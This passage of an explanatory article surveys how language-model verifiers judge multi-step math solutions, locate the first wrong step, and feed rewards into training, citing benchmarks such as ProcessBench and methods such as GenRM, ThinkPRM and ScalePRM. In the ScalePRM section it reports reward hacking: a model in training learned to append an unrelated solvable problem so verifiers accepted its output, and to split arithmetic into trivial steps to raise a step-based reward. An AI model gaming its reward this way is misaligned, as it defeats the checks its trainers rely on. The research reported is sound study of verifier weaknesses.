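# Recomputing steps and locating the first error when language models verify multi-step reasoning

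## What does a verifier do, and what can support its verdict?

A language model usually answers a mathematical question by writing out steps that lead to an answer, and some of those steps may be wrong. A *verifier* is a language model that reads such a solution and judges whether the solution, or a particular step in it, is correct. Developers use verifiers to choose among candidate answers, to supply rewards while training other models, and to alert people to arguments that need a second look. A verifier can give only a verdict, or it can first redo the intermediate results and name the earliest wrong step. The evidence is mixed on whether this extra work improves the verdict.

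A verifier can accept a wrong solution or step (a *missed error*) or reject a correct one (a *false alarm*). It can also reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, by blaming a sound step and overlooking the faulty one. It is therefore useful to measure separately how often the verdict is correct, how often the verifier locates the error correctly, and whether acting on the verdict improves anything. A method can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another.

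Verifiers of this kind date from 2021, when *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. The team sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the mark. Letting that model pick the best of 100 new solutions helped about as much as making the solver thirty times larger. The team acknowledged that some solutions reached the right answer through flawed reasoning and were still marked right. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), annotators marked the first step with a major mistake, and the team compared training on these marks with training on final answers. The two methods gave similar rates of wrong answers, but the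 reasoning differed more. One model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone still had a wrong step in 12.4% of its right-answer solutions, against 3.8% for a model rewarded step by step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) released PRM800K, about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems. A model trained on those labels chose solutions with the right answer for 78.2% of a set of test problems, ahead of both a model trained on outcomes and a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues attributed the contrast with the similar error rates found in 2022 to scale, since they had collected far more step labels.

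### A solution with one wrong step

A solution here means a problem together with an ordered list of steps, the last of which normally states the answer. What counts as one step depends partly on layout, because some models start a new paragraph after every equation while others put several deductions in one paragraph. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of step-by-step solutions, used a language model to redivide the text into steps of comparable size before anyone labelled them.

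One of their cases is short enough to carry through the whole discussion. The problem is to find the integer *n* between 0 and 180 for which cos *n*° = cos 568°. A small open model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, wrote the solution, and the numbering starts from 0:

- Step 0 recalls that the cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1 subtracts 360° from 568° and concludes that cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2 asserts that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and hence that cos 208° = cos(−28°).
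- Step 3 uses the fact that cos(−θ) = cos θ to turn cos(−28°) into cos 28°.

The chain leads to *n* = 28, but the correct answer is 152. Step 2 drops the minus sign from the identity cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. Numerically, cos 208° ≈ −0.883, while cos 28° ≈ +0.883. Steps 0, 1 and 3 are each true on their own.

### The forms a judgement can take

A *bare verdict* is a label or a score with no written check before it. For the cosine solution, it could be the word "incorrect" or a 6% probability that the solution is right. Either verdict would be correct, but we can't tell from the output whether the verifier detected the lost sign or merely tends to reject solutions written in that style.

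A verifier can instead return one label per step, such as correct for steps 0 and 1 and incorrect for step 2. A model trained to do this is a *process reward model*, whereas an outcome model of the 2021 type learns from final answers. Many process reward models produce a probability for each step and no text. Lightman and colleagues multiply these probabilities to get a single score for the solution. If a model gave the four steps 0.98, 0.97, 0.10 and 0.60, the product would be about 0.06, with nearly all of the drop coming from step 2. One can also locate the error by taking the earliest step that scores below some threshold, though the location then depends on the threshold chosen.

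A *rationale* is text that the verifier writes before its verdict to explain the check. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model first generates a critique of the current step, given the problem and the steps so far, and then scores the step with the critique as an additional input. The score is often the probability the model assigns to "yes" as against "no". Some of these models also write and run code as part of the check. A *critic* is a general language model that does something similar without special training, when a prompt asks it to examine the solution and report errors.

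A model produces text from left to right, so a reason that comes after the verdict cannot have shaped it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a study of physics solutions, asked verifiers for a verdict, then the number of the first wrong step, then a confidence, and last a one-sentence reason. That reason may be useful to a reader, but because it follows the verdict, it is not a rationale in the sense used here. This does not apply to any hidden reasoning before the output.

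A rationale may comment on a solution without checking it. "Every step applies a standard identity" is a bad rationale of this kind for accepting the cosine solution. *Recomputation* requires more, because the verifier must derive a result again and compare it with the one in the solution. For step 2, it would evaluate both sides, get −0.883 and +0.883, and find that they differ. ProcessBench includes a critique of this solution by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model. To check the identity in step 2, the model instead tested it at 30°, got √3/2 on one side and −√3/2 on the other, and identified step 2 as the earliest error.

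The verifier could also solve the problem from scratch, get 152, and compare that with the solution's answer of 28. A *reference answer* is an answer the verifier uses for comparison, whether somebody supplies it or the verifier works it out. The mismatch here is enough to reject the solution, but it doesn't show which step is wrong.

The last form of judgement is the index of the *first error*, the earliest step that is wrong given the problem and the steps before it. Naming that step is *localisation*. The index is 2 for the cosine solution, and ProcessBench uses −1 for a solution without errors. A verifier can give an index without any text, but in practice people combine it with other forms of judgement. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs the model to read from the beginning, stop at the first faulty step, quote it, explain the fault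 and then give a verdict.

### Why the first error is the usual target

Step 3 of the cosine solution is hard to label because it is a true statement about cosines, but in the argument about cos 568° it transforms a quantity that was already wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe the general case. If one step computes *x* = 2 when *x* should be 3, the later steps may follow every rule of algebra and still operate on the wrong number. Whether those later steps count as correct depends on the labeling convention, which varies.

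Uesato and colleagues counted every step from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), which labels proof steps with the help of a formal proof checker, does the same. Under this rule, steps 0 to 3 of the cosine solution are labelled correct, correct, incorrect, incorrect. *BioPRM* (2026), which deals with laboratory protocols, does not automatically count later steps as wrong after an error, so step 3 would be labelled correct. In the main phase of PRM800K, the labellers stopped at the first bad step, so step 3 would have no label. The three conventions treat step 3 differently, but all put the first error at step 2.

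A second reason to aim for the first error is that its index also gives the verdict, since a solution is correct exactly when it has no first error. Lightman and colleagues observe that when a solution has no easily checked final answer, judging it amounts to finding its first mistake. But a verifier can be right that a solution fails and wrong about where. In the example above, it might blame step 3, where the answer 28 appears, instead of the step that lost the sign.

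Looking only for the first error does not remove every dispute, because people also disagree about what makes a step wrong. The hardest case is a true claim that the solution has not justified. It counts as an error in the *LeanPRM* labels. ProcessBench treats a missing justification as an error only when it affects the validity of the solution, and Yeadon and colleagues do not treat an omitted proof as an error in itself. They do, however, count a false claim as an error even if the solution later repairs it or never uses it. These rules can change a verifier's score. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' verifier scores 8 points lower on ProcessBench than one trained on PRM800K. They suspect that the difference in convention accounts for most of this gap, but they have not tested this directly.

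*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) remarked that the literature had no formal definition of a correct step and proposed one based on two axioms. If every step is correct, the final answer is right, and if any step is incorrect, the final answer is wrong. This definition is convenient for proving theorems, but it rules out solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step, which turn out to be common.

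### The ProcessBench task and its labels

ProcessBench contains 3,400 cases. In each, the verifier receives a problem and a numbered solution and must return the index of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. Wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications that affect the result all count as errors. The problems come from the test sets of GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), and the mostly harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open Qwen and Llama models, all released in 2024, wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues chose the cases so that half the solutions in each subset had the right final answer.

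The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination first. They still hesitated over the harder problems when unsure of the right approach, so the team gave them the reference solutions and answers. Three annotators looked at each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same index. If no three agreed, the team discarded the solution. About 30% of solutions were discarded for this reason or because they failed other checks during annotation. Among the solutions kept, the first three annotators all agreed on 95.9% of the fully correct GSM8K solutions, but on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

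So the labels are probably good, partly because the benchmark leaves out cases that experts could not agree on. A verifier checking unfiltered solutions would face those cases too. Annotators also find it harder to agree on where an error is than on whether there is one. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators scored the same 18 physics solutions. Pairs of them agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% when a difference of one step was allowed.

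### Localisation F1

The benchmark needs a score that a verifier cannot inflate by always giving the same answer. Let *a* be the percentage of fully correct solutions for which the verifier returns −1, and *b* the percentage of flawed solutions for which it returns the right step. *Localisation F1* is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

A verifier with *a* = 95 and *b* = 45 has an F1 of 2 × 95 × 45 / 140, or about 61, whereas the ordinary average would be 70. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, especially when the two are far apart. A verifier that accepts every solution has *a* = 100 and *b* = 0, which gives an average of 50 but an F1 of 0. A verifier that finds fault with every solution also has an F1 of 0.

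Real models come close to both extremes. On Omni-MATH, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct accepted 98.3% of the correct solutions and located 0.9% of the errors, for an F1 of 1.8. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located 32.0% of the errors, which sounds much better until one sees that it accepted only 0.8% of the correct solutions. Its F1 was 1.6. (Commercial models of 2026 score between about 80 and 85 on the benchmark as a whole.)

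Because *a* and *b* come from separate groups of solutions, the score does not depend on how many flawed solutions a subset contains. But a verifier that rejects a flawed solution and names the wrong step as the first error scores zero on it, just like one that accepts the solution. On the cosine problem, for example, "Incorrect, step 3" is the right verdict but gets no credit. A verifier with *b* = 45 could therefore be rejecting anywhere from 45% to all of the flawed solutions. To learn whether a technique improves the verdict, one has to measure verdict accuracy separately.

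### Right answers that hide wrong steps

Half of the solutions selected for ProcessBench had right final answers and half had wrong ones. The labels were not evenly split, though, because annotators found unsound steps in some solutions with right answers.

| Subset | Fully correct solutions | Flawed solutions | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 193 | 207 | 7 of 200 (3.5%) |
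| MATH | 406 | 594 | 94 of 500 (18.8%) |
| OlympiadBench | 339 | 661 | 161 of 500 (32.2%) |
| Omni-MATH | 241 | 759 | 259 of 500 (51.8%) |

On Omni-MATH, a checker that only compared final answers with a perfect answer key would pass 259 of the 759 flawed solutions, about a third. The share rose with difficulty for all the models that wrote solutions, and no single model accounted for the rise. Part of the rise may be due to length, since flawed solutions average 8.6 steps in Omni-MATH and 5.3 in GSM8K, and more steps give more chances for an error.

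These percentages can't safely be applied to current systems or other tasks without checking what they count. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied texts, reports that 49.5% of the chains with at least one unfaithful step still reach the right answer. This looks similar to the Omni-MATH figure, but it is a share of all flawed chains, whereas ProcessBench reports a share of all right answers. Calculated as in *GRACE*, the ProcessBench figure would be 521 of 2,221, or 23%, but it would mean little because the selection fixed the proportion of right answers in advance.

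In the more recent physics study, Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. Of the 154 solutions with a right answer, 24 (about 16%) contained a false step. This is lower than the ProcessBench figure, but the subject, models and labelling rules all differ, so the comparison does not establish a trend. In eight of the 24, the false step was part of an abandoned approach or a mistake that the model itself corrected. In seven it was a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip too small to change the answer. Only two solutions had a real failure in the argument for the answer. One of these answered a question about whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but gave the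 invalid reason that the amplitude decreases.

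## Is a verdict more accurate when the checking is written out first?

The cleanest test would be to ask one model for verdicts with and without a written rationale and change nothing else. Few experiments do this. Most compare verifiers that also differ in size, training data or the amount of text they produce, so a higher score for the verifier that writes a rationale may have another cause.

### Scores on ProcessBench

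The 2024 results on ProcessBench are the least controlled of these comparisons. Zheng and colleagues tested process reward models that wrote no text and critics that wrote out their checks. A selection of their localisation F1 scores:

| Verifier | Writes a rationale | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of all four subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | no | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | no | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
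| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | yes | 26.8 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | yes | 76.2 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | yes | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | yes | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | yes | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The five existing process reward models had average scores between 26.6 and 42.1. Zheng and colleagues trained a new one on the human labels of PRM800K, and it scored 56.5. The best critics scored higher than all of these, and their lead was larger on the harder problems. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the critics being able to reason before they label a step.

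Other differences could explain the lead just as well. None of the process reward models had more than 8 billion parameters, while the open critics went up to 72 billion. The open critics also checked each solution eight times, and a majority vote decided the index. Some of the process reward models were trained on automatic labels, which counted a step as good if continuing from it often led to the right final answer. Such labels are unreliable when many solutions with right final answers contain wrong steps.

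At a fixed size, however, a model trained to output only labels did better than critics that write out their checking. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scored 19.9 as a critic, but 56.5 after Zheng and colleagues trained it on PRM800K to output only labels. No critic with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored above 32.6. For small models, then, training on human step labels helped far more than writing out the checking. This comparison is also confounded, because only one of the two versions was trained for the task.

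The commercial models of 2026 score about 80 to 85, no higher than o1-mini did in 2024. Prompts and sampling differ between studies, so this doesn't mean that models have become worse at the task. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) presents PRO, a method that separates the step where an error becomes visible from the step where it originated. With four different underlying models, PRO accepted 91% to 95% of the correct GSM8K solutions and located 68% to 81% of the errors. These rates give an F1 between about 79 and 87 on GSM8K, the easiest subset, where o1-mini scored 93.2.

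### How a written check becomes a score

To compare written checks with bare scores, it helps to have both come out as a number. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, proposed a simple way to do this, which they called GenRM. Earlier verifiers replaced the part of a language model that predicts the next word with a new part that outputs a score. GenRM keeps the ordinary model and asks it whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "Yes" as its next word. For a problem *x* and a solution *y*, the direct version is

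*r*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(Yes | *x*, *y*)

This is a bare verdict. In the other version, the model first writes a rationale *v*, and the probability then depends on that text as well:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(Yes | *x*, *y*, *v*), where *v* is a sample from *p*(· | *x*, *y*)

(Both formulas leave out the fixed instructions, which are part of the input.) Because the rationale is a random sample, a second attempt may produce a different one and a different score. Zhang and colleagues therefore sample *K* rationales and take the mean:

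*r*(*x*, *y*) = (1/*K*) × [*p*(Yes | *x*, *y*, *v*₁) + … + *p*(Yes | *x*, *y*, *v*ₖ)]

Suppose a verifier writes four rationales for the cosine solution. In three of them, it tests the identity in step 2, finds the lost sign, and gives probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.03. In the fourth, it accepts the identity and gives 0.90. The mean is 0.25, so the solution gets a low score even though one check failed. If the verifier had written only one rationale, it would have had a one-in-four chance of missing the error.

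In one published example, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The solution divides 90 by the total of 7.5 hours and concludes that editing took 12% of the time. Converting the minutes to hours first gives the correct answer, 20%. A conventional classifier scored this solution at 0.84. GenRM's rationale identified the missing conversion, and its mean score over 32 rationales was 0.25. On a harder algebra problem, the classifier scored a wrong solution at 0.83 and GenRM scored it at 0.44, so a fair number of the 32 rationales probably missed that error.

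### Shared base models, different training

Zhang and colleagues ran a fairer test than the ProcessBench comparison by training a conventional classifier, a direct GenRM and a GenRM with rationales from the same Gemma models (2 to 9 billion parameters). They mainly used the verifiers for *best-of-N* selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the verifier picks the one it scores highest. The direct GenRM did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so it made little difference whether the verdict was a number or a word. The GenRM with rationales did better than both. When it chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of GSM8K problems solved rose from 73% for a single solution to 93.4%.

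Much of that rise comes from having any decent verifier, since the rationale version's lead over the classifier was smaller where Zhang and colleagues give both figures. After training on grade-school problems only, the rationale version reached 91.1% on elementary mathematics, against 90.6% for the classifier. The figures were 56.1% and 53.0% on college mathematics, and 53.5% and 50.0% on abstract algebra. The rationale version was also more accurate at classifying individual solutions as right or wrong. The study did not measure how well either version located the first error.

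However, the classifier was trained on solutions marked right or wrong, while the rationale version was trained on explanations written by Gemini 1.0 Pro, a more capable model with access to a reference solution. Part of the gain may come from this extra supervision. Writing rationales was not enough on its own, though. Gemini 1.0 Pro, prompted to write 32 rationales per solution, was a worse verifier than the small trained models.

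Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reward Models That Think*, applied the idea to single steps and to models that had already learned to reason at length. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview to check solutions from PRM800K in writing, and kept a check only if it was reasonably short and all its step labels matched the human ones. They trained their verifier, ThinkPRM, on just a thousand of these checks, with about 8,000 step labels in total. For comparison, they trained a classifier from the same base model on all 712,000 labels in PRM800K.

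ThinkPRM beat the classifier by up to 8 F1 points on the two hardest subsets of ProcessBench. When the 1.5-billion-parameter versions guided a search for solutions to MATH problems, ThinkPRM led by about 5 percentage points. In best-of-N selection on MATH, it matched or beat the classifier, depending on the number of solutions. Although the verifiers had trained only on mathematics, ThinkPRM also led by 8 points on graduate-level physics questions and by 4.5 on programming problems.

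This is a striking result for so few labels, though the count somewhat understates the supervision ThinkPRM received. The labels served only to filter the written checks, which came from a 32-billion-parameter model that was the best open critic on ProcessBench at the time. The classifier was trained on human labels without such a teacher. It also did not use its base model's ability to reason in text, which may be a particular handicap for a base model built for reasoning.

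Before this training, the base models were poor critics. Some tried to solve the problem instead of checking the solution, and some repeated themselves until they ran out of space. Changing a few words of the prompt could shift F1 by 3 or 4 points. Training on the thousand examples raised the smallest model's F1 by more than 70 points. Since many of the earlier outputs contained no usable verdict, part of that gain must come from learning to finish and to use the right format.

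### ScalePRM: verdicts, step labels and rationales from one source

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, came closer to isolating the rationale, because their verifiers shared both a base model and a source of training data. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct wrote eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution in writing, without access to the right answer. The team used these checks to train three versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

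- The *verdict-only* version outputs "Yes" or "No" for the whole solution.
- The *step-label* version outputs "correct" or "incorrect" for each step, followed by the overall verdict.
- The *rationale* version explains each step before labelling it, and also ends with the overall verdict.

A single written check can be wrong, so the team tried several ways to improve the training data. In *step-level voting*, Qwen3-32B checks the same solution 16 times, and the majority decides each step's label. The team then randomly picks one check that agrees with the majority on every step. In *outcome-level voting*, the majority of the 16 checks decides only the overall verdict. In *meta-critique*, the model criticises its own first check and merges the criticism into a revised one. The team also ran a reference-guided condition, in which the checker was given the correct answer.

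Voting did improve the labels. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps by hand without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed with the step-level vote on 89% of them, compared with 76% for single checks. The verifiers trained on better labels also scored higher on ProcessBench (average F1):

| Source of the training data | Step labels only | Rationales and step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
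| Meta-critique | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Outcome-level voting | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Outcome-level voting, then meta-critique | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Step-level voting | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| Reference-guided | 66.4 | 63.2 |

The version without rationales is ahead in every row. The version with rationales is ahead in only 3 of the 24 comparisons on individual subsets, all of them on the easier problems in GSM8K or MATH. It is behind in all 12 comparisons on the harder problems in OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

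Written checking still contributed, since every label in the training data came from a written check by Qwen3-32B. The smaller model seems to have learned to reproduce the conclusions without writing out the reasoning. It may have done worse with rationales because they made up most of the text it learned to predict, leaving only a few words of judgement. Each solution also came with just one rationale, which could be faulty even where its labels were right. The gap is smaller for the two methods that rely on voting alone (1.6 and 1.8 points) than for single checks (4.1), which fits this explanation, but the team did not test it.

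### Why rationales won when the verifiers served as rewards

Rahman and colleagues then used the verifiers trained on step-level votes to train another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 solutions to a problem, and each received a reward of 1 if the verifier's overall verdict was "Yes" and the format was valid, and 0 otherwise. The training method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepted 4 of the 16 solutions, the result would be about +1.73 for each accepted solution and −0.58 for each rejected one. Training on these values makes the model more likely to write solutions like the accepted ones.

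This time the rationale version did better. Across six mathematics tests, the model trained with it solved an average of 47.4% of the problems, compared with 44.1% for the step-label version and 43.9% for rewards based on the known right answers. Before this training, the model solved 34.5%.

The study includes the verdict-only version only in this part, and reports its results on just three tests (MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students). Average scores on these tests were 33.5% with verdicts only, 34.0% with step labels and 41.1% with rationales. Labelling the steps before the verdict therefore made the reward barely more useful, while explaining them added another 7 points. The paper doesn't report how accurate the verdict-only model's verdicts were, and the model can't have a ProcessBench score because it names no step.

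Rahman and colleagues attribute the success of the rationale version to the "richer feedback" in its explanations. That can't be quite right for this experiment, because the model in training never receives the explanations, only a signal based on the yes-or-no verdict. If the rationales helped, they must have done so by changing the verdicts.

The rationales may have improved the verdicts but not the locations, which would reconcile the two results. The ProcessBench score depends on where the verifier locates the error, whereas the reward depends only on whether it rejects the solution. A verifier that became slightly worse at locating the error but better at detecting that a solution contained one would produce this reversal. Checking this would require the verdict accuracy of all three versions on the same solutions, which the paper doesn't give.

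The solutions also differed, since ProcessBench has a fixed collection, while those in training came from a single model and kept changing as it learned. ThinkPRM's results in physics and programming suggest that rationales may help a verifier judge unfamiliar solutions, but they did not prevent exploitation. In runs without strict format rules, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it could solve, and the verifiers accepted the whole text. This happened within 50 to 100 training steps with the step-label and rationale versions, and at about step 400 with the verdict-only version.

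Chance is a less likely explanation, though it could account for part of the gap. Each AIME test has only 30 problems, so the rationale version's 3.3-point lead on each amounts to one extra problem. However, the rationale version led on all six tests, and averaging over 16 attempts per problem widens the gap on the three tests above from about 3 to about 7 points. These results don't rule out variation between training runs.

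The reward described so far ignores the step labels, but the team also tried variants that use them. The best variant reinforced only the steps labelled correct in accepted solutions and discouraged only the steps labelled incorrect in rejected ones, which raised the three-test average from 41.1% to 44.0%. The worst variant added the share of correct steps to the reward, which taught the model to split simple arithmetic into many trivial steps.

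### The same model with and without a rationale

Testing one model on the same items with its reasoning on and off rules out differences in training. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for judging the steps of AI agents that use tools, does this with Qwen3-8B. Reasoning modestly improved the model's accuracy, by 6.1% on individual steps and 5.3% on locating the first error. However, GPT-5.2-Chat clearly outperformed the "thinking" version of GPT-5.2 on conversations with several turns. Those two models may also differ in training, and the paper suggests that the chat model was specially tuned for dialogue.

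*PRISM-Bench* (2025) tests whether models can find the first wrong step in written reasoning about visual puzzles. Asking for reasoning before the answer changed accuracy only slightly. It also took much longer, and some models reached the length limit before giving an answer. The models tested included GPT-5 and o3, which normally reason internally before they respond, so they may have reasoned even when asked to answer directly.

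Writing a rationale first sometimes makes the judgement less accurate. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked four models to judge which of two responses people would prefer. In most conditions the models scored the responses from 1 to 9, with or without a brief explanation first. Wang and colleagues averaged the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the most likely score. With this method, models were more accurate without the explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B, scoring one response at a time, rose from 72.7% to 79.3% on the benchmark RewardBench when it skipped the explanation. GPT-4o barely changed, from 87.4% to 88.0%.

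Wang and colleagues explain this by *sharpening*, in which writing an explanation first narrows the range of scores a model is likely to give. Suppose that without an explanation, a model gives response A a 60% chance of scoring 7 and a 40% chance of scoring 8, and response B a 55% chance of 7 and a 45% chance of 6. The means are 7.4 and 6.55, so A wins. If the model writes an explanation first, it commits to one line of argument and may then give both responses a 7 with near certainty, losing its slight preference for A. The measurements fit this account. For single responses on RewardBench, the spread of scores (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama-3.1-8B when it wrote an explanation, and from 0.103 to 0.039 for GPT-4o.

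It is unclear how far this applies to checking a proof or a calculation. A preference between two acceptable responses is often a matter of degree, whereas the cosine solution either dropped a minus sign or didn't. In the same study, explanations also helped when the smaller models chose the better of two responses directly. Without explanations, the accuracy of Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for judging, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one benchmark.

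Wang and colleagues used one explanation per judgement, while GenRM averages over 32, which should restore some of the lost spread because different explanations lead to different scores. Khalifa and colleagues report a similar problem with ThinkPRM, whose scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1. A score of 0.99 after a single explanation is therefore less informative about the model's uncertainty than it seems.

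### Is it the checking or the extra computation?

A verifier that writes 3,000 words before its verdict does far more computation than one that outputs a single number. Its advantage might come mostly from that extra computation rather than from the content of the check. None of the experiments above gives a verdict-only model the same amount of computation to use in some other way, so they don't test this directly. But several results suggest that the amount of text doesn't explain the advantage.

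Khalifa and colleagues found that the accurate checks by an untrained 14-billion-parameter model were usually shorter than 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while many of the inaccurate ones ran to 7,000 or 8,000. When they made the verifiers re-examine their own checks at increasing length, the untrained model got worse beyond 16,000 tokens. With the same number of tokens, ThinkPRM beat it by 7.2 points. They also trained one verifier on 65,000 checks whose step labels were all correct, and another on 128,000 checks for which only the last label had to agree with the final answer. The verifier trained on the smaller set was clearly better, and since both wrote out their checks, the difference must lie in what they wrote.

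Extra attempts help, at least up to a point. Zhang and colleagues found that averaging over two rationales was better than using one, and that performance kept improving with more. Khalifa and colleagues found that, for a given number of tokens, sampling several separate checks worked about as well as extending one, and slightly better in some cases.

Whether written verification is the best use of the computation is a different question. The obvious alternative is to skip verification, generate more solutions and take the most common answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two at equal cost. If one solution costs 1 unit, a check costs λ units, and each of *S* solutions gets *V* checks, the total cost is

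*C* = *S*(1 + λ*V*)

λ was 2 for their trained verifiers because a check could be twice as long as a solution. Without verification, a budget of 72 units covers 72 solutions. With four checks per solution, each solution uses 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 units, so the budget covers only 8. With 32 checks, each solution uses 65 units, so the budget covers only one and there are no others to choose from.

If a problem is hard and each solution independently has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 72 solutions is right is 97.5%. With 8 solutions it is 34%, and even a perfect verifier can't do better than that. Voting could fail even with 72 solutions, because only three or four would be right on average, and they would win only if no wrong answer came up more often. Verification is therefore most useful when there are enough solutions to include a right one but the right answer is not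 the most common.

With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH problems and 32 checks per solution, verification matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, but that comparison leaves out the computation used for the checks. When total computation was equal, voting was better at small budgets, and verification needed 8 times the computation to catch up. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, while verification went on to beat voting's best result by 3.8%, using 128 times the computation. In other combinations of models and tests, verification needed between 4 and 64 times the computation to match voting. It helped most on hard problems. On the 2024 AIME, it almost doubled voting's success rate but needed 256 times the computation.

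A verifier trained for the task needed as little as one-sixteenth of the computation that a prompted one needed to reach the same success rate. Singhi and colleagues estimated that, as the compute budget *C* grows, the best number of solutions rises with *C* to the power 0.57 and the best number of checks per solution with *C* to the power 0.39. With ten times the budget, one would generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and run about 2.5 times as many checks on each.

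Voting involves no verdicts, so these results don't show whether written checks are better than bare scores. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares the two on the 2025 AIME. The score-only verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, while Heimdall, which wrote rationales, had 32 billion. Scoring 32 solutions with the small verifier added 2% to the compute used to generate them, while one round of written checks took over 50% more compute than generating the solutions.

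Choosing the solution with the highest bare score out of 32 gave the right answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a simple majority vote. Weighting the vote by these scores raised accuracy to 68.8%. For small and medium budgets, this kind of combination also beat Heimdall, whose verdicts were likewise combined with the vote. The largest lead was 15.3 percentage points, with a time limit of 13.8 minutes per problem.

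That lead reflects the number of solutions more than the quality of the verdicts. According to the published timings, 13.8 minutes is enough to generate about 16 solutions and score them with the score-only verifier, but only one or two with Heimdall. With two more minutes, Heimdall could handle four, and the score-only verifier's lead shrank to 2.8 points. Beyond 22.5 minutes, roughly the computation needed to generate 35 solutions, Heimdall was better. Because Heimdall was also some twenty times larger than the score-only verifier, we can't tell how much of its advantage at large budgets came from writing out the checks.

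## How does a verifier recompute a step?

Recalculating a step is most useful when the new result doesn't depend on the old one. A verifier that has just read "cos 208° = cos(−28°)" may try to justify this equation instead of calculating cos 208° itself. Developers have tried to make the check more independent by hiding the stated result from the model, having a program do the arithmetic, or translating the whole solution into a form that a program can evaluate. All of these methods still rely on a language model to choose what to calculate, and it can choose the wrong calculation.

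### Checking a step with its result in view

The simplest method is to give the model the problem, the earlier steps and the step in question, and have it work through the step in prose. For step 2 of the cosine solution, a good check would involve writing 208° as 180° + 28°, concluding that cos 208° = −cos 28°, and finding the missing sign, whereas in a poor check the model would only mention that some identity connects θ with 180° − θ, without applying it.

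Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, built a verifier of this kind called ParaStepVerifier, which checks each step in a separate call to the model. The prompt includes the later steps to show where the argument is going, but the model must judge the step only by the problem and the steps before it. The prompt also lists errors to look for, such as guesses, circular arguments, mishandled inequalities and logical fallacies. It leaves out calculation errors because ordinary programs can often handle them.

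The test set, MathOlympiadEval, has 204 competition problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Mathematics graduate students graded the solutions. The score was F1 for detecting flawed solutions, so it doesn't measure whether the checker located the error. With QwQ-32B as the checker, F1 was 52.9 when the model judged each solution in a single call, 57.6 with one call per step, 66.7 with a single call plus the list of errors, and 74.3 with one call per step plus the list. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the corresponding scores were 75.9, 73.7, 82.8 and 83.4, so nearly all of the gain came from the list.

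Most of the solutions were flawed, so a verifier can score well just by rejecting most of them. Among the 146 problems with a final answer, about 60% of the solutions had unsound reasoning, and a verifier that rejected every one would score an F1 of about 75. Part of the improvement in these scores may therefore come from rejecting more solutions, rather than from getting better at telling good ones from bad.

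### Regenerating the step without seeing it

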